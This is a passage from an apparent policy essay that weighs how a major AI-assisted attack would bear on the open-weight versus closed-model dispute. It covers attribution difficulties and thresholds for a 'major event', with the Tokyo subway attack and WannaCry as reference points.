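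The kind of model an attacker is likely to use matters to the dispute over limits. If an attack relies on a poorly protected closed model, better use of existing safeguards might have prevented it, and governments could require those safeguards without banning open release. If it relies on an open-weight model, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could argue that governments should have stopped the model's publication, while Kapoor and Narayanan could argue that its spread was inevitable and that defenders should have prepared.

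The prediction is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because it covers every model except closed ones with good safeguards. People may argue afterwards about whether the safeguards were good, since a successful attack will make any safeguards look poor. Investigators may also struggle to identify which model an attacker used. A company can search its records for a customer's conversations, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no record that anyone else can find. Known cases could therefore make closed models look more dangerous, relative to open ones, than they are.

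The threshold for a major event is low enough to include attacks that society could recover from. The Tokyo subway attack would have passed it because of the number of injuries, and WannaCry would have passed it because of the financial damage, although neither depended on today's AI and WannaCry was not a conventional terrorist attack. One event of this size would be a strong reason to repair whatever failed, but it would not show whether defences could contain an epidemic, the case where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want a lasting limit.
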